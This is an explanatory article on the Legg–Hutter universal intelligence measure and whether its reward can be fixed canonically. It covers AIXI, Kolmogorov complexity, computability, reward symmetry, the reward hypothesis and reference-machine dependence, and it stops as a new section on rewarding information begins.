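# Can the reward in the Legg–Hutter intelligence measure be fixed canonically, and which versions of the measure can be computed?

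## The Legg–Hutter measure and the ideas it rests on

The Legg–Hutter measure, written Υ (upsilon), is a mathematical definition of machine intelligence. It scores an agent by the reward it can expect to collect across all environments a computer could simulate, giving more weight to simpler environments. The definition takes the reward as given. In *Intervention Complexity as a Canonical Reward and a Measure of Intelligence*, McCane (2026) asks whether that reward is inherently arbitrary or whether there is a canonical one, meaning a reward that stated conditions determine without further choice by the person measuring. McCane's candidate, intervention complexity, yields a different reward for each resource counted, such as program length or execution time. The choice of resource determines whether the resulting measure is computable.

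Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter developed the measure over three papers. *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents* (2005) defined intelligence informally as an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They reached this definition by collecting definitions from psychologists and keeping what most of these had in common, which was roughly an entity that interacts with its surroundings, has some objective there, and does not fully know the surroundings in advance. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006) turned the informal definition into a formula by replacing "agent", "goal" and "wide range of environments" with mathematical objects, and *Universal Intelligence* (2007) defended the formula at length.

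### Agents, environments and reward

The agent and the environment take turns without end. The environment sends a perception, which consists of an observation and a reward, and the agent replies with an action. Actions and perceptions come from finite sets, and each reward is a rational number between 0 and 1. The history is the record of everything exchanged so far, written o₁r₁a₁o₂r₂a₂ and so on.

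A policy, π, is the rule, possibly probabilistic, by which an agent chooses its next action from the history. The measure represents an agent only by its policy, so the agent's internal workings do not affect its score. An environment, μ, is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward for any history.

Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a game. Somebody tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses the number of heads, winning both coins if the guess is right. The action is the guess (0, 1 or 2), the observation is how the coins landed, and the reward is a dollar or zero. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which is right half the time. If the coins are heavily biased, another guess may be better, and a good agent would notice this from the history and switch.

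A reward signal gives an agent a goal through a number that indicates how good the current situation is. This requires neither a built-in goal, which would limit each agent to that one goal, nor an explanation in words, which presupposes language and doesn't work well even on a dog. Trainers condition animals in the same way. In a narrow sense every agent then has the same goal, to collect as much reward as possible. What earns the reward differs from one environment to the next, so specifying an environment also specifies a task.

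Legg and Hutter acknowledge in their 2006 paper that a universe includes no notion of reward for particular agents. In their view, the most accurate approach would add a third component to the agent and the environment: a goal system, which looks at the environment's state and decides the rewards. They made the goal system part of the environment because that was sufficient for their purposes. McCane's question is in effect about the goal system.

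The sum of rewards over an endless interaction can be infinite, and the ranking of two agents can depend on when one stops counting. In an example from the same paper, the reward equals the action, 0 or 1. One agent always acts at random. Another chooses 0 for the first 100 cycles, then 1 until cycle 5,000, and acts at random after that. The first agent does better early on, the second does better in the middle stretch, and their average rewards per cycle are the same in the long run.

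The usual remedy in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains agents by reward, is discounting. One multiplies a reward that lies i steps ahead by γ to the power i, where γ is some number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 0.7 counts as about 0.42 if it is ten steps away and about 0.004 if it is a hundred steps away. Such an agent effectively plans about 20 steps ahead. Legg and Hutter did not want this, since for every horizon there is a task that needs a longer one (five steps will do for tic-tac-toe but not for chess), and since they were after a single measure and not a family of measures with a dial on it. They require instead that the rewards from an environment never add up to more than 1. The value of a policy in an environment is then the expected total:

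V(π, μ) = E(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …) ≤ 1

The measure has no discount parameter. Instead, the environment's schedule of rewards determines how much early success matters relative to late success. The coin game, for instance, satisfies the bound if a right guess in round k earns 2^(−k) dollars. A policy that always guesses "one head" then has a value of 1/2, and one that guesses uniformly at random has a value of 1/3.

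The last restriction is that the environment's probabilities must be computable. Without it, there would be uncountably many environments, some with no finite description, and nobody could test an agent in those on a computer. The restriction still allows environments that behave randomly. For example, the rule "heads with probability one half" is computable, even though a typical infinite sequence of coin flips is not.

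### Kolmogorov complexity and the reference machine

There are infinitely many computable environments, so if they all had the same positive weight, the weights would have an infinite sum. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives the same four numbers for k = 1 to 4, but its next value is 58, which no examiner would accept.

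Preferring the simple hypothesis can go wrong. In another of their examples, a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" of each one, and the player keeps a note by answering "Yes". By the thirteenth note any sensible player says "Yes", but this time the questioner shoots the player. A player who had not seen the pattern might have survived. The example shows why a measure of intelligence should reward inference that works well on average over many environments, even if it fails in some.

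To make "simple" exact they use Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits x is the length of the shortest program that produces it:

K(x) = min { length of p : U(p) = x }

Here U is the reference machine, a universal Turing machine, which is an idealised computer that can run any program. It is in effect a programming language fixed in advance. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. Most strings can't be compressed much, because there are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2^(n−10) programs shorter than n − 10 bits. Fewer than one string in a thousand can therefore be compressed by more than 10 bits.

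The rules that describe environments can be enumerated as μ₁, μ₂, μ₃ and so on, and the complexity of an environment, K(μ), is the Kolmogorov complexity of its number on this list. K(μ) measures how long a description the environment needs, not how hard it is to do well there. A complex environment can be trivially easy, because it may give the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

K depends on the reference machine, but only up to a point. Take two universal machines, U and U′. Because U′ is universal, there is a program q that makes it simulate U. Put q in front of the shortest program for x on U, and the result is a program for x on U′. The complexity of x on U′ therefore exceeds its complexity on U by at most the length of q, and q is the same for every x. The argument also runs the other way round, so there is a constant c, fixed by the two machines alone, such that

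|K_U(x) − K_U′(x)| ≤ c for every string x.

This is the invariance theorem. Milovanov (2026), in *Limit on the computational power of C-random strings*, uses the same idea to define universality. A machine is universal if, for any other machine, there is a constant such that the complexity of every string on the first machine exceeds its complexity on the other by at most that constant.

A constant hardly matters for long strings, but it can matter a good deal for short descriptions, which carry most of the weight in Υ. A 10-bit difference changes an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024, so the reference machine remains a free choice, as does the reward.

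### The formula

The measure is the sum, over every environment, of the agent's value there times the environment's weight:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ), where μ runs over the set E

- E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. It stands for the "wide range of environments" in the informal definition.
- V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of the policy π in the environment μ, and stands for the ability to achieve goals.
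- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight. Each extra bit in an environment's shortest description halves it.

The goal has no symbol of its own. It is inside μ, because the rewards are part of what the environment returns.

The sum is finite because the reference machine is a prefix machine, which means that no valid program is the beginning of another valid program. For such a machine the weights add up to at most 1, and no V exceeds 1, so Υ always lies between 0 and 1.

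Suppose, as a toy example, that there are only two environments and that the agent can go "up" or "down" in both. In environment A, the agent's k-th action earns 2^(−k) if it is "up" and nothing otherwise. In environment B, the agent earns 2^(−k) if action k+1 differs from action k, so the first action earns nothing. The maximum total reward is 1 in each environment. Assume that A has complexity 3 and B has complexity 5, which gives them weights of 1/8 and 1/32. These complexities are invented, since the true ones would depend on the reference machine.

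One agent always goes "up". The other alternates, starting with "up". In A, the alternating agent earns reward on its odd-numbered actions, for a total of 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + … = 2/3.

| Agent | Total reward in A | Total reward in B | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "up" | 1 | 0 | 1/8 × 1 + 1/32 × 0 = 12/96 ≈ 0.125 |
| Alternating | 2/3 | 1 | 1/8 × 2/3 + 1/32 × 1 = 11/96 ≈ 0.115 |

The agent that always goes "up" scores slightly higher, although it earns nothing in B. With equal weights, the alternating agent would have won by 5/3 to 1. These scores are partial because the full sum has infinitely many more terms.

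Legg and Hutter rank agents by argument, because nobody has computed the full sum for an interesting agent. An agent that acts at random comes near the bottom. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played championship chess, also scores very low, because it excels in only one environment, which is fairly complex and so has a small weight, and can do nothing in the others. A crude learner that keeps a table of which action tended to bring reward after which observation should beat Deep Blue, because many environments have some regularity that such a table can capture. A learner whose table goes one step further back should do better still, and one that also plans two steps ahead should do even better. This ordering matches what most people would say about generality, and it is the main evidence Legg and Hutter offer that the formula is sensible.

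Legg and Hutter chose not to compare an agent with a population, as an IQ score does, because machines may differ by orders of magnitude and the population would change with every advance in technology. Their measure also ignores how much computation the agent uses. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), which does count the computation of the system it studies, notes this as a feature of the Legg–Hutter approach. The argument for ignoring computation is that if limited resources are a fact of nature, a definition of intelligence doesn't need to mention them, and if they are not, it would be odd to deny that a vastly more powerful machine was intelligent. We would not consider a rat with human-level abilities more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. This is a fair reason to leave resources out of the agent's score, but McCane's proposal uses them to define the reward.

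Another objection is that the measure averages over too broad a set of environments. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Legg and Hutter, grants that performance across all computable environments may be the wrong standard for systems meant to be useful in our world. It replies that narrowing the set would introduce further strong assumptions, at least implicitly.

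### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, predates the measure. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about which environment it is in, and gives each one the prior weight 2^(−K(μ)). After every perception, it updates these weights by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. It then considers all possible continuations and takes the action with the greatest expected future reward.

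In the toy case, such an agent starts out treating A as four times as likely as B, because their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. Its first action is "up", which immediately earns 1/2 in A and nothing in B, so the agent learns which environment it is in. It then keeps going "up" in A or starts to alternate in B. It collects the full reward of 1 in both environments, so its partial score is 1/8 + 1/32 = 15/96, the highest possible.

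The general case works the same way. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, describe the weighted blend of all environments as a single environment, the universal mixture ξ. Expected reward in a blend is the blend of the expected rewards, so a policy's value in ξ is the policy's Legg–Hutter score:

V(π, ξ) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ) = Υ(π)

Their version uses a slightly wider class of environments and discounts rewards instead of bounding their total. By definition, AIXI is a policy that maximises value in ξ, so it also maximises Υ. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) likewise lists maximal Legg–Hutter intelligence and optimality for a Bayesian agent as the same property.

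AIXI's top score is therefore not independent evidence for either the agent or the measure. Legg and Hutter say they derived Υ from an ordering of agents that Hutter had built to reflect the equations for AIXI. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that the top score also requires the agent and the measure to share the same reference machine. The score is an average over environments, so another agent may well do better in a particular one. For example, the agent that always goes "up" does better in A because it happens to start with the right habit.

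### A short primer on computability

A quantity is computable if an algorithm that always halts can calculate its value to any requested precision. For example, the square root of 2 is computable because we can calculate its first thousand digits in finite time and be sure they are right.

Some quantities allow only a weaker kind of approximation. A quantity is lower semicomputable if an algorithm can produce larger and larger lower bounds that converge to it, without showing how far the current bound is from the true value. It is upper semicomputable if an algorithm can do the same with smaller and smaller upper bounds. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) adds the still weaker notion of limit computability, which requires only that an algorithm can produce a sequence of guesses that converges to the right value. The guesses may go up and down along the way. One can stop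 such an algorithm at any time and read off a provisional answer, but can't tell how good it is.

K is upper semicomputable. We can approximate K(x) by running all programs in parallel, a few steps at a time, and recording the length of the shortest one that has halted with output x so far. This length is an upper bound on K(x) and eventually equals it, but we can't generally tell when it does, because a shorter program that is still running might yet output x or might run forever. As the bound on K(x) decreases, the corresponding approximation to 2^(−K(x)) increases towards its true value, so the weights in Υ are lower semicomputable.

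The halting problem is to decide whether a given program will ever halt, and no algorithm solves it for all programs. Suppose a program H could always correctly decide whether a program p halts when it receives its own text as input. Then one could write a second program, D, which runs H on p and does the opposite, looping forever if the verdict is "halts" and stopping if the verdict is "runs forever". Given its own text, D would halt exactly if it does not halt, so H cannot exist. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out that an interpreter can still confirm that a program halts, by running it until it does. No general method can confirm that a program will never halt.

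A similar argument shows that K is not computable. If it were, one could write a program that goes through all strings in order, computes the complexity of each, and prints the first one whose complexity exceeds a number N. This program consists of the code for K, a search loop and the number N, so if N is large enough, the program is far shorter than N bits, yet it prints a string that no program that short can produce. Every weight in Υ contains K, so Legg and Hutter present Υ as a definition rather than a practical test. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) calls this the measure's major downside.

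AIXI is harder to compute than K. Leike and Hutter proved that in its standard form, with an infinite future, AIXI is not even limit computable. Part of the reason is that two actions may be exactly equally good, and it is hard to find out that they are tied. An agent that settles for actions within a small margin of the best avoids this problem, and it is limit computable with a suitable definition of value.

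An oracle is a device that a program can consult during a computation to answer questions it might be unable to settle by itself. The standard example is an oracle for the halting problem, which makes K computable. A program can go through all programs in order of length, use the oracle to skip those that don't halt, run the others, and stop at the first one that prints x. But even this oracle cannot settle halting for programs that themselves consult it. That takes a stronger oracle, which has the same limitation for programs that consult it, and so on. These levels form the arithmetical hierarchy, which theorists use to say how uncomputable something is.

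Given enough time, a program with an oracle that answers questions of the form "is the complexity of x at most k?" can solve the halting problem, whatever the universal machine. If the program has to finish in polynomial time (within a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's length), whether it can still solve the problem depends on the machine. Earlier work had found universal machines for which it can, and Milovanov constructed one for which it can't.

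An oracle need not answer uncomputable questions. It may also stand for a database, as *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* says, or for an environment together with a fixed procedure for querying it. For a deterministic environment, the oracle can be a table of the environment's responses to each history, so that a program can look up what an action would lead to without taking it. McCane distinguishes an "oracle" version of intervention complexity from a "bare" one, and the most natural reading of "oracle" there is this kind of access to the environment's own dynamics.

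## In what sense the reward and the reference machine are arbitrary

McCane reads the Legg–Hutter measure as depending on a reward that somebody has to specify from outside. Genewein and colleagues instead describe the measure as an agent's average performance over all computable environments with all computable reward functions, with simpler combinations counting for more. In their account, an environment's dynamics determine how its state changes and what the agent perceives, and its reward function assigns a number to each combination of state change and action. Nobody has to pick a reward, because the average already includes every computable one.

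The formula bears this out. The set E contains the toy environment A, in which "up" earns reward, and it also contains an environment that behaves in exactly the same way except that "down" earns the reward. One can describe any such environment by describing its dynamics D and then adding whatever it takes to specify the reward function R. Its weight is therefore roughly

2^(−K(D)) × 2^(−K(R given D))

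where K(R given D) is the length of the shortest program that produces R when it already has D. So for any one set of dynamics, Υ spreads its weight over every computable goal, and goals that are easy to state get most of it.

The two readings differ on what a canonical reward would achieve. If McCane is right, it would fill a gap. If the measure already averages over rewards, a canonical reward would replace that average with a single goal for each set of dynamics. At present an agent needs the reward signal to find out what the task is, since it has to go "up" where "up" is rewarded and "down" where "down" is rewarded. With one fixed reward for each set of dynamics, a designer could build the reward rule into the agent, which would then only have to learn the dynamics. The measure would therefore be narrower than the one Legg and Hutter wanted, which was of the ability to achieve goals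 in general.

Still, McCane's reading is partly right, because averaging doesn't remove all of the arbitrariness. The dynamics of a maze or a weather system don't seem to determine what counts as doing well there. The average includes every answer instead of choosing one, but it still depends on conventions about which signal is the reward, what sign and scale it has, and how much weight each environment gets.

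The choice of reward signal matters because an agent may be pursuing something else. An agent that tries to see as many different observations as possible may be good at exploring, but it is scored on whatever reward it happens to receive. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* explains that agents can't be scored on their own utility functions because an agent could then score well simply by having a function with high values.

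Scaling the rewards in an environment has the same effect on Υ as changing the environment's weight. Halving every reward leaves the best policy there unchanged but halves the environment's contribution to Υ, exactly as an extra bit of complexity would. The rewards can't add up to more than 1, but any scale within that limit is allowed. The sign of the reward is a less obvious case, but there is a good test for it.

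### Inverting the rewards

Reward inversion replaces every reward r with 1 − r, so the best outcome becomes the worst. Inversion requires a discounted version of the measure, such as Leike and Hutter's, in which every value lies between 0 and 1. Under Legg and Hutter's original bound on total reward, an environment that gives no reward would give a reward of 1 at every step after the inversion, and the total would be infinite. As long as the environment never stops responding, inversion changes the value of a behaviour from V to 1 − V. In a discounted version of environment A, the value of always going "up" drops from 1 to 0, and the value of alternating drops from 2/3 to 1/3.

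An agent that is good at collecting reward can be made good at avoiding it by adding a converter that inverts each reward before the agent sees it. The combination has all the skill of the original agent. Leike and Hutter conclude that a very low score is just as hard to reach as a very high one. The lowest possible score belongs to the agent that minimises expected reward in the universal mixture, which they call AIXI's twin sister. Computable policies can come arbitrarily close to the lowest and highest scores, but none attains either.

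So agents without ability score somewhere in the middle of the scale, not at the very bottom. Leike and Hutter call it natural to give an agent that acts at random a score of exactly 1/2, by using a symmetric prior of the kind proposed in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. Legg and Hutter's informal ranking put the random agent near the bottom, which is fair only among agents that are trying to get reward.

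The zero point of the reward is also a convention, and it affects behaviour whenever the interaction can end. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give an example with two actions. The first always gives a reward of 1. The second gives a reward of 2, but each time it is taken, there is a one-half chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. With a discount factor of 2^(−t) at step t, always taking the safe action is worth 1 and always taking the risky one is worth 2/3. If we subtract 2 from every reward, the safe action yields −1 at each step, for a total of −1, while the risky action yields 0, so the risky policy becomes better. If the interaction could not end, the subtraction would lower both values equally and leave their order unchanged.

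### A machine that treats reward and punishment alike

Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, make the role of the reward's sign precise. They let rewards range from −1 to 1, so that environments can punish as well as reward, and define a mirror image for every environment and every agent. An environment's mirror image has the same dynamics but opposite rewards, and an agent's mirror image acts as the agent would if the sign of every reward it received were reversed. An agent's mirror image in a mirrored environment earns the negative of what the agent earns in the original.

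Their main result is that, on a suitable reference machine, an agent's mirror image has the negative of the agent's score:

Υ(mirror image of π) = −Υ(π)

In any environment, the mirrored agent earns the negative of what the original agent earns in the mirrored environment. If every environment has the same weight as its mirror image, summing over all mirrored environments is the same as summing over all environments, so the mirrored agent's score is −Υ(π). An agent that ignores rewards is its own mirror image, so its score equals its own negative and must be 0.

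The mirror image of the toy environment A gives a reward of −2^(−k) for going "up" at step k. An agent that always goes "up" gets 1 in A and −1 in the mirror image, and with equal weights these cancel. An agent that starts with "up" but switches to "down" for good if it is punished gets 1 in A and loses only 1/2 in the mirror image. Its total is positive only because it responds to the reward. This is a sensible property for a measure of intelligence. Under the original convention, with no negative rewards, an agent that repeats one action forever still gets a positive score by luck.

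The result holds under these conditions:

- The set of possible rewards is finite, lies between −1 and 1, and contains −r whenever it contains r.
- The measure covers only computable environments in which every agent's expected total reward exists and lies between −1 and 1. An environment that alternates forever between rewards of 1 and −1 is out, because its total never settles.
- The reference machine gives every environment the same complexity as its mirror image.

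Any universal machine can easily be modified to satisfy the last condition by requiring each program to begin with one of two keywords, POS or NEG. After POS, the new machine runs the rest of the program as the old one would. After NEG, it does the same but reverses the sign of the rewards, both in the history the program reads and in the prediction it returns. Every program for an environment then has a counterpart of equal length for the environment's mirror image. The construction also needs an encoding of histories and probabilities in which no code word is the ending of another, and such encodings exist. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* had already used an initial bit in this way.

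Symmetry removes the bias towards one sign but leaves open what a negative score means. Alexander and Hutter compare an agent with a strongly negative score to someone who gets every answer wrong on a true-false test. That takes as much knowledge as getting every answer right, and it may be deliberate. On this view, the absolute value of Υ is the better measure of intelligence. They don't choose between Υ and its absolute value, but say that Υ measures performance and its absolute value measures the ability to push rewards consistently to one extreme or the other.

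Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) encountered a related problem in *Measuring universal intelligence* while designing a test that could be administered in practice. Their test has to work with a small sample of environments and few interactions in each, so a couple of environments that give high rewards whatever the agent does could dominate the result. They therefore require environments to be balanced in expected score, so that it makes sense to add up the results. They also require environments to react immediately and to discriminate between agents.

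The coin game from the previous section can illustrate balancing, if we take random guessing as the baseline. Random guessing has a value of 1/3. If we subtract a third of the prize in each round, random guessing is worth 0 and always guessing "one head" is worth 1/6. A score above zero then means the player did better than chance. Alexander and Hutter's mirror images achieve this only on average, by cancelling good luck in one environment with bad luck in another, whereas balancing does it within each environment. But balancing also depends on a convention, the choice of baseline. If the game had two buttons that both meant "one head", a player pressing buttons at random would be right more often, and we would have to subtract more.

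### Whether a reward can express every goal

Averaging over all computable rewards covers all goals only if every goal can be expressed as a reward, a claim known as the reward hypothesis. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, puts it this way: everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of some number the agent receives.

The hypothesis fails if the reward must be Markov, meaning that it can depend on the current state and action (and perhaps the next state) but not on the earlier history. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, by Abel, Dabney and colleagues, gives examples of tasks that a designer can't convey to a learning agent through such a reward. Suppose there are two states with the same two actions in each, and the designer wants the agent to choose a different action in each state but doesn't care which goes where. If both acceptable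 policies are optimal, then both actions are optimal in both states, so choosing the same action in both states is also optimal, which the designer didn't want. A Markov reward can't express "always move in the same direction" on a grid for a similar reason.

Such cases also arise among randomly generated tasks. Abel and colleagues found an efficient algorithm that determines whether a suitable reward exists, and ran it on 200 random tasks for each setting, in small environments that mostly had four states and three actions. Each task was a set of acceptable policies. In nearly all settings some tasks had no suitable reward, and the share of such tasks grew as the acceptable policies became less alike.

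Υ escapes this particular problem, because a reward in the Legg–Hutter setting may depend on the whole history. The environment can remember what Bob did in one state and pay him only if he does something different in the other. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out in general what a goal must be like for a reward to express it. They treat a goal as a preference between probability distributions over histories, and start from the four axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern laid down for rational preferences:

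- Completeness: of any two options, one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: preferences don't go round in circles.
- Independence: if A is better than B, then a coin flip between A and C is better than the same coin flip between B and C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

A preference that satisfies all four has a utility function u, which gives each history a number such that the preferred option always has the higher expected utility. We can then define the reward for each step as the change in u during that step, so that the rewards add up to the utility of the whole history.

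That reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. Bowling and colleagues proved that a Markov reward requires a fifth axiom, which is also sufficient when combined with the other four. Under this axiom, putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their values by a factor that depends only on that step. Alice's task violates the axiom because changing the first step reverses which of the two options is preferred for the second action.

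Some reasonable goals violate the original four axioms, and no reward of any kind can express them. In an example from the same paper, the goal is to maximize one measure of success, such as profit, provided that the expected amount of a second, such as safety, is not negative.

| History | Profit | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 1 | −1 |
| RL | 1 | −1 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

A coin flip between RL and RR is better than the certainty of LL, because the coin flip has an expected safety of 0, which is acceptable, and LL is not acceptable. If each option is mixed half and half with RR, both become acceptable, but the first has an expected profit of 1/4 and the second has 1/2, so the second is now better. This reversal violates independence. A designer can still approximate such a goal by giving safety a weight relative to profit, but then needs some basis for choosing the weight.

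The ban on negative rewards excludes further goals. Suppose the goal is never to break a vase, with utility 1 if the vase stays whole forever and 0 otherwise. With negative rewards, the environment can give 1 at the start and −1 if the vase breaks. Without them, the agent keeps whatever it received before breaking the vase. For the total to be 0 whenever the vase breaks, however late, the agent must receive nothing while the vase is whole, so an agent that never breaks it also gets 0. The environment could instead give 2^(−k) at every step k at which the vase is whole, but this expresses a different goal, for which breaking the vase very late is almost as good as never breaking it.

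Wyeth and Hutter drop the reward. They define a version of AIXI that maximises the expected value of a utility function on whole histories, so the environment only needs to supply observations. To guarantee that a best policy exists, they require the utility function to be continuous, which means roughly that events far enough in the future make very little difference. They show why this matters with an agent that gets utility 1 − 1/t if it first presses a button at step t. The agent should press the button at some point, but waiting one more step is always better, so no policy is best.

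This version can handle a wider range of goals, but it no longer averages over them. The utility function is separate from the environments and applies in all of them, so somebody has to choose it unless it can be derived from the environment, as several earlier proposals tried to do. McCane takes the Legg–Hutter measure to have a separately chosen utility function of this kind. If the reward stays inside the environment, nobody has to choose a goal, and how much each goal counts depends only on the weights, which come from the reference machine.

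### How much one environment can count

The invariance theorem might suggest that the reference machine hardly matters. Legg and Hutter expected the constant in it to be small for reasonable machines. Hibbard, in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, proved that this is not enough to protect the measure. Pick any environment μ and any margin ε, however small. There is a reference machine on which every agent's score satisfies

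V(π, μ)/2 ≤ Υ(π) < V(π, μ)/2 + ε

A single environment of one's choice thus determines every agent's score, up to ε.

The proof constructs the machine. Start with an ordinary universal machine and choose n so that 2^(−n) is less than ε. For ε = 0.001, n = 10 will do. The new machine handles programs as follows:

1. The one-bit program "1" computes μ, so μ gets a weight of 1/2.
2. Programs that start with between one and n zeros followed by a 1 never halt, so they contribute nothing.
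3. If a program starts with n + 1 zeros, the machine removes them and runs the rest as the ordinary machine would.

The new machine is still universal because it can run every program. But every environment other than μ now needs at least eleven extra bits, and these environments have a combined weight of less than 0.001.

Suppose μ is chess against some fixed opponent. If Deep Blue achieves a value of 0.9 in μ, its score is at least 0.45. A general learner that has to work out the rules by trial and error, and only achieves a value of 0.3, scores less than 0.151. This reverses Legg and Hutter's informal ranking. Alexander and Hutter point out that one could see this as a feature, since a machine on which chess is easy to program gives a measure of chess intelligence. That is reasonable if one wants a family of measures, but Υ was meant to be a single measure.

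A small constant between the two machines does not prevent this rigging. The rigged machine needs only eleven extra zeros to run the ordinary machine's programs. To run the rigged machine's programs, the ordinary machine needs a description of μ and a few more instructions, which together are also short if μ is simple.

A useful measure has to favour some environments over others, so giving them all the same weight does not avoid the problem. Equal weighting is possible only in a finite model. Hibbard showed that if the environments in such a model never return to an earlier state, and all those with the same number of states have equal weight, then every agent has the same score, namely the average of the possible rewards. In such a collection, an environment's past gives no information about its future, so there is nothing to learn.

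Whether simple environments should get the most weight is also debatable. When we use Occam's razor to predict something, the programs are candidate answers, and it makes sense to prefer short ones. In Υ the programs are the environments that test the agent, and Hibbard argues that longer programs are harder tests and so arguably deserve more weight. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also give complex environments more weight than Υ does. Legg and Hutter favoured simple environments because they wanted to reward agents for using Occam's razor correctly. Both sides have a point, but they disagree about what a test of intelligence should reward, so no theorem about machines will settle the matter.

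Hibbard suggested basing the reference machine on an ordinary programming language with numerical operations, because such languages suit the physical world. This would rule out the rigged machine above, but the measure would then depend on the choice of language and on a judgement about our world.

### Bad priors

Leike and Hutter showed that a badly chosen reference machine can ruin AIXI as well as the measure. AIXI's prior beliefs come from this machine, and Leike and Hutter constructed two priors that make AIXI behave badly.

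The indifference prior applies when only the agent's first m steps count. Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1. The new machine reads the first m bits of each program as a mask and flips the agent's action wherever the mask has a 1. It then runs the rest of the program on these scrambled actions. All masks of length m have equal weight, so whatever the agent does, the scrambled actions are equally likely to be any sequence. Averaged over the masks, the agent's actions make no difference to what it perceives in the first m steps. Every policy is therefore optimal, and all agents have the same score. Leike and Hutter consider this machine unnatural because it has no programs shorter than m bits and a larger m would need a different machine.

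The dogmatic prior is more worrying because it needs no such limit on the agent's lifetime. It can be built around any computable policy π, however bad. The construction uses an environment that behaves exactly like the universal mixture as long as the agent follows π, but gives reward 0 forever once the agent deviates. The prior assigns this environment a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary universal mixture a weight of ε/2. It is a legitimate universal prior, since every environment still has some weight.

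An agent with this prior can't learn that the threat is empty. While it follows π, the threatening environment and the ordinary mixture make the same predictions, so no observation changes their relative probabilities. With ε = 0.01, the agent remains about 99% confident that deviating leads to permanent zero reward. It therefore values deviating at less than 0.01, and keeps following π as long as it expects more than that from π. For example, suppose the task is to predict a sequence of bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct prediction, and π gets only every third bit right. AIXI with this prior will also get a third of them right, while guessing at random would get half.

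An AIXI agent with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the lowest possible value when the measure uses an ordinary reference machine. An ordinary AIXI can also score this low if we change the measure instead. We construct an environment that gives reward 0 forever if the agent starts with AIXI's first action and reward 1 forever if it starts with any other, and we give this environment a weight of 1 − ε. AIXI then scores at most ε, while an agent that starts differently scores at least 1 − ε. For any computable policy, including one that does nothing, there is a universal prior under which its score is within ε of the highest possible.

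The obvious way to compare agents without weighting environments is to say that one agent beats another if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. An agent that no other agent beats is Pareto optimal. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal. If two policies ever act differently after the same history, for each policy there is a computable environment that reproduces this history, then gives reward 1 forever after that policy's action and 0 forever after any other. So neither policy beats the other, and the comparison can't show which agent is more intelligent.

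All of these machines and priors are contrived, and a natural machine might give sensible results, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of "natural". Requiring that the machine and a reference machine can each simulate the other with a short program just moves the problem to the choice of the reference machine, as Leike and Hutter note. They also describe Markus Müller's attempt to base the choice on how machines simulate one another. He considered how probable it is that one machine simulates another, given the length of the program needed, and looked for a distribution over machines that this process would leave unchanged, but no such distribution exists.

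Requiring symmetry between reward and punishment narrows the choice of machine a little, but it doesn't prevent rigging, since any machine has a symmetric version. Alexander and Hutter describe a symmetric machine on which one environment and its mirror image dominate the score. The environment gives a reward of 0.01, then waits for the agent to type in a program. It deducts 0.51 when the agent does so, and gives a reward of 1 if the program ever halts. An agent that types in a program therefore ends up with 0.5 if the program halts and −0.5 if it doesn't. Since one can design an agent to type in any given program, an algorithm that could tell in general whether an agent's intelligence on this machine is positive or negative would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Whether such an algorithm exists for some other symmetric machine is an open question.

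It is unclear how much this matters for real comparisons. The theorems show that some machines give absurd rankings, but not that two ordinary programming languages would disagree about any agents we care about. Genewein and colleagues think the choice of machine may matter in practice, although they note that theorists often treat it as irrelevant in the limit.

A canonical reward would not stop the measure from depending on the reference machine. Even if a rule assigned exactly one reward function to each set of dynamics, the measure would still add up results over all dynamics, using weights that come from the reference machine. Hibbard's proof works for any environment, whatever its reward, so one can take any set of dynamics, attach its canonical reward, and construct a machine on which that one environment determines every agent's score to within ε. If the canonical reward depends on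 program length, as one version of intervention complexity does, the reference machine affects the reward as well as the weights.

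## Earlier attempts to derive a reward from the environment or the agent

Long before McCane, researchers looked for rewards that nobody has to specify. Some proposals reward an agent for learning about its environment, others reward it for having influence over that environment, and others infer a goal from how the agent behaves. Any of these could in principle replace the reward in Υ, provided it works in every computable environment and leaves no choices to the person doing the measuring.

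### Rewarding information

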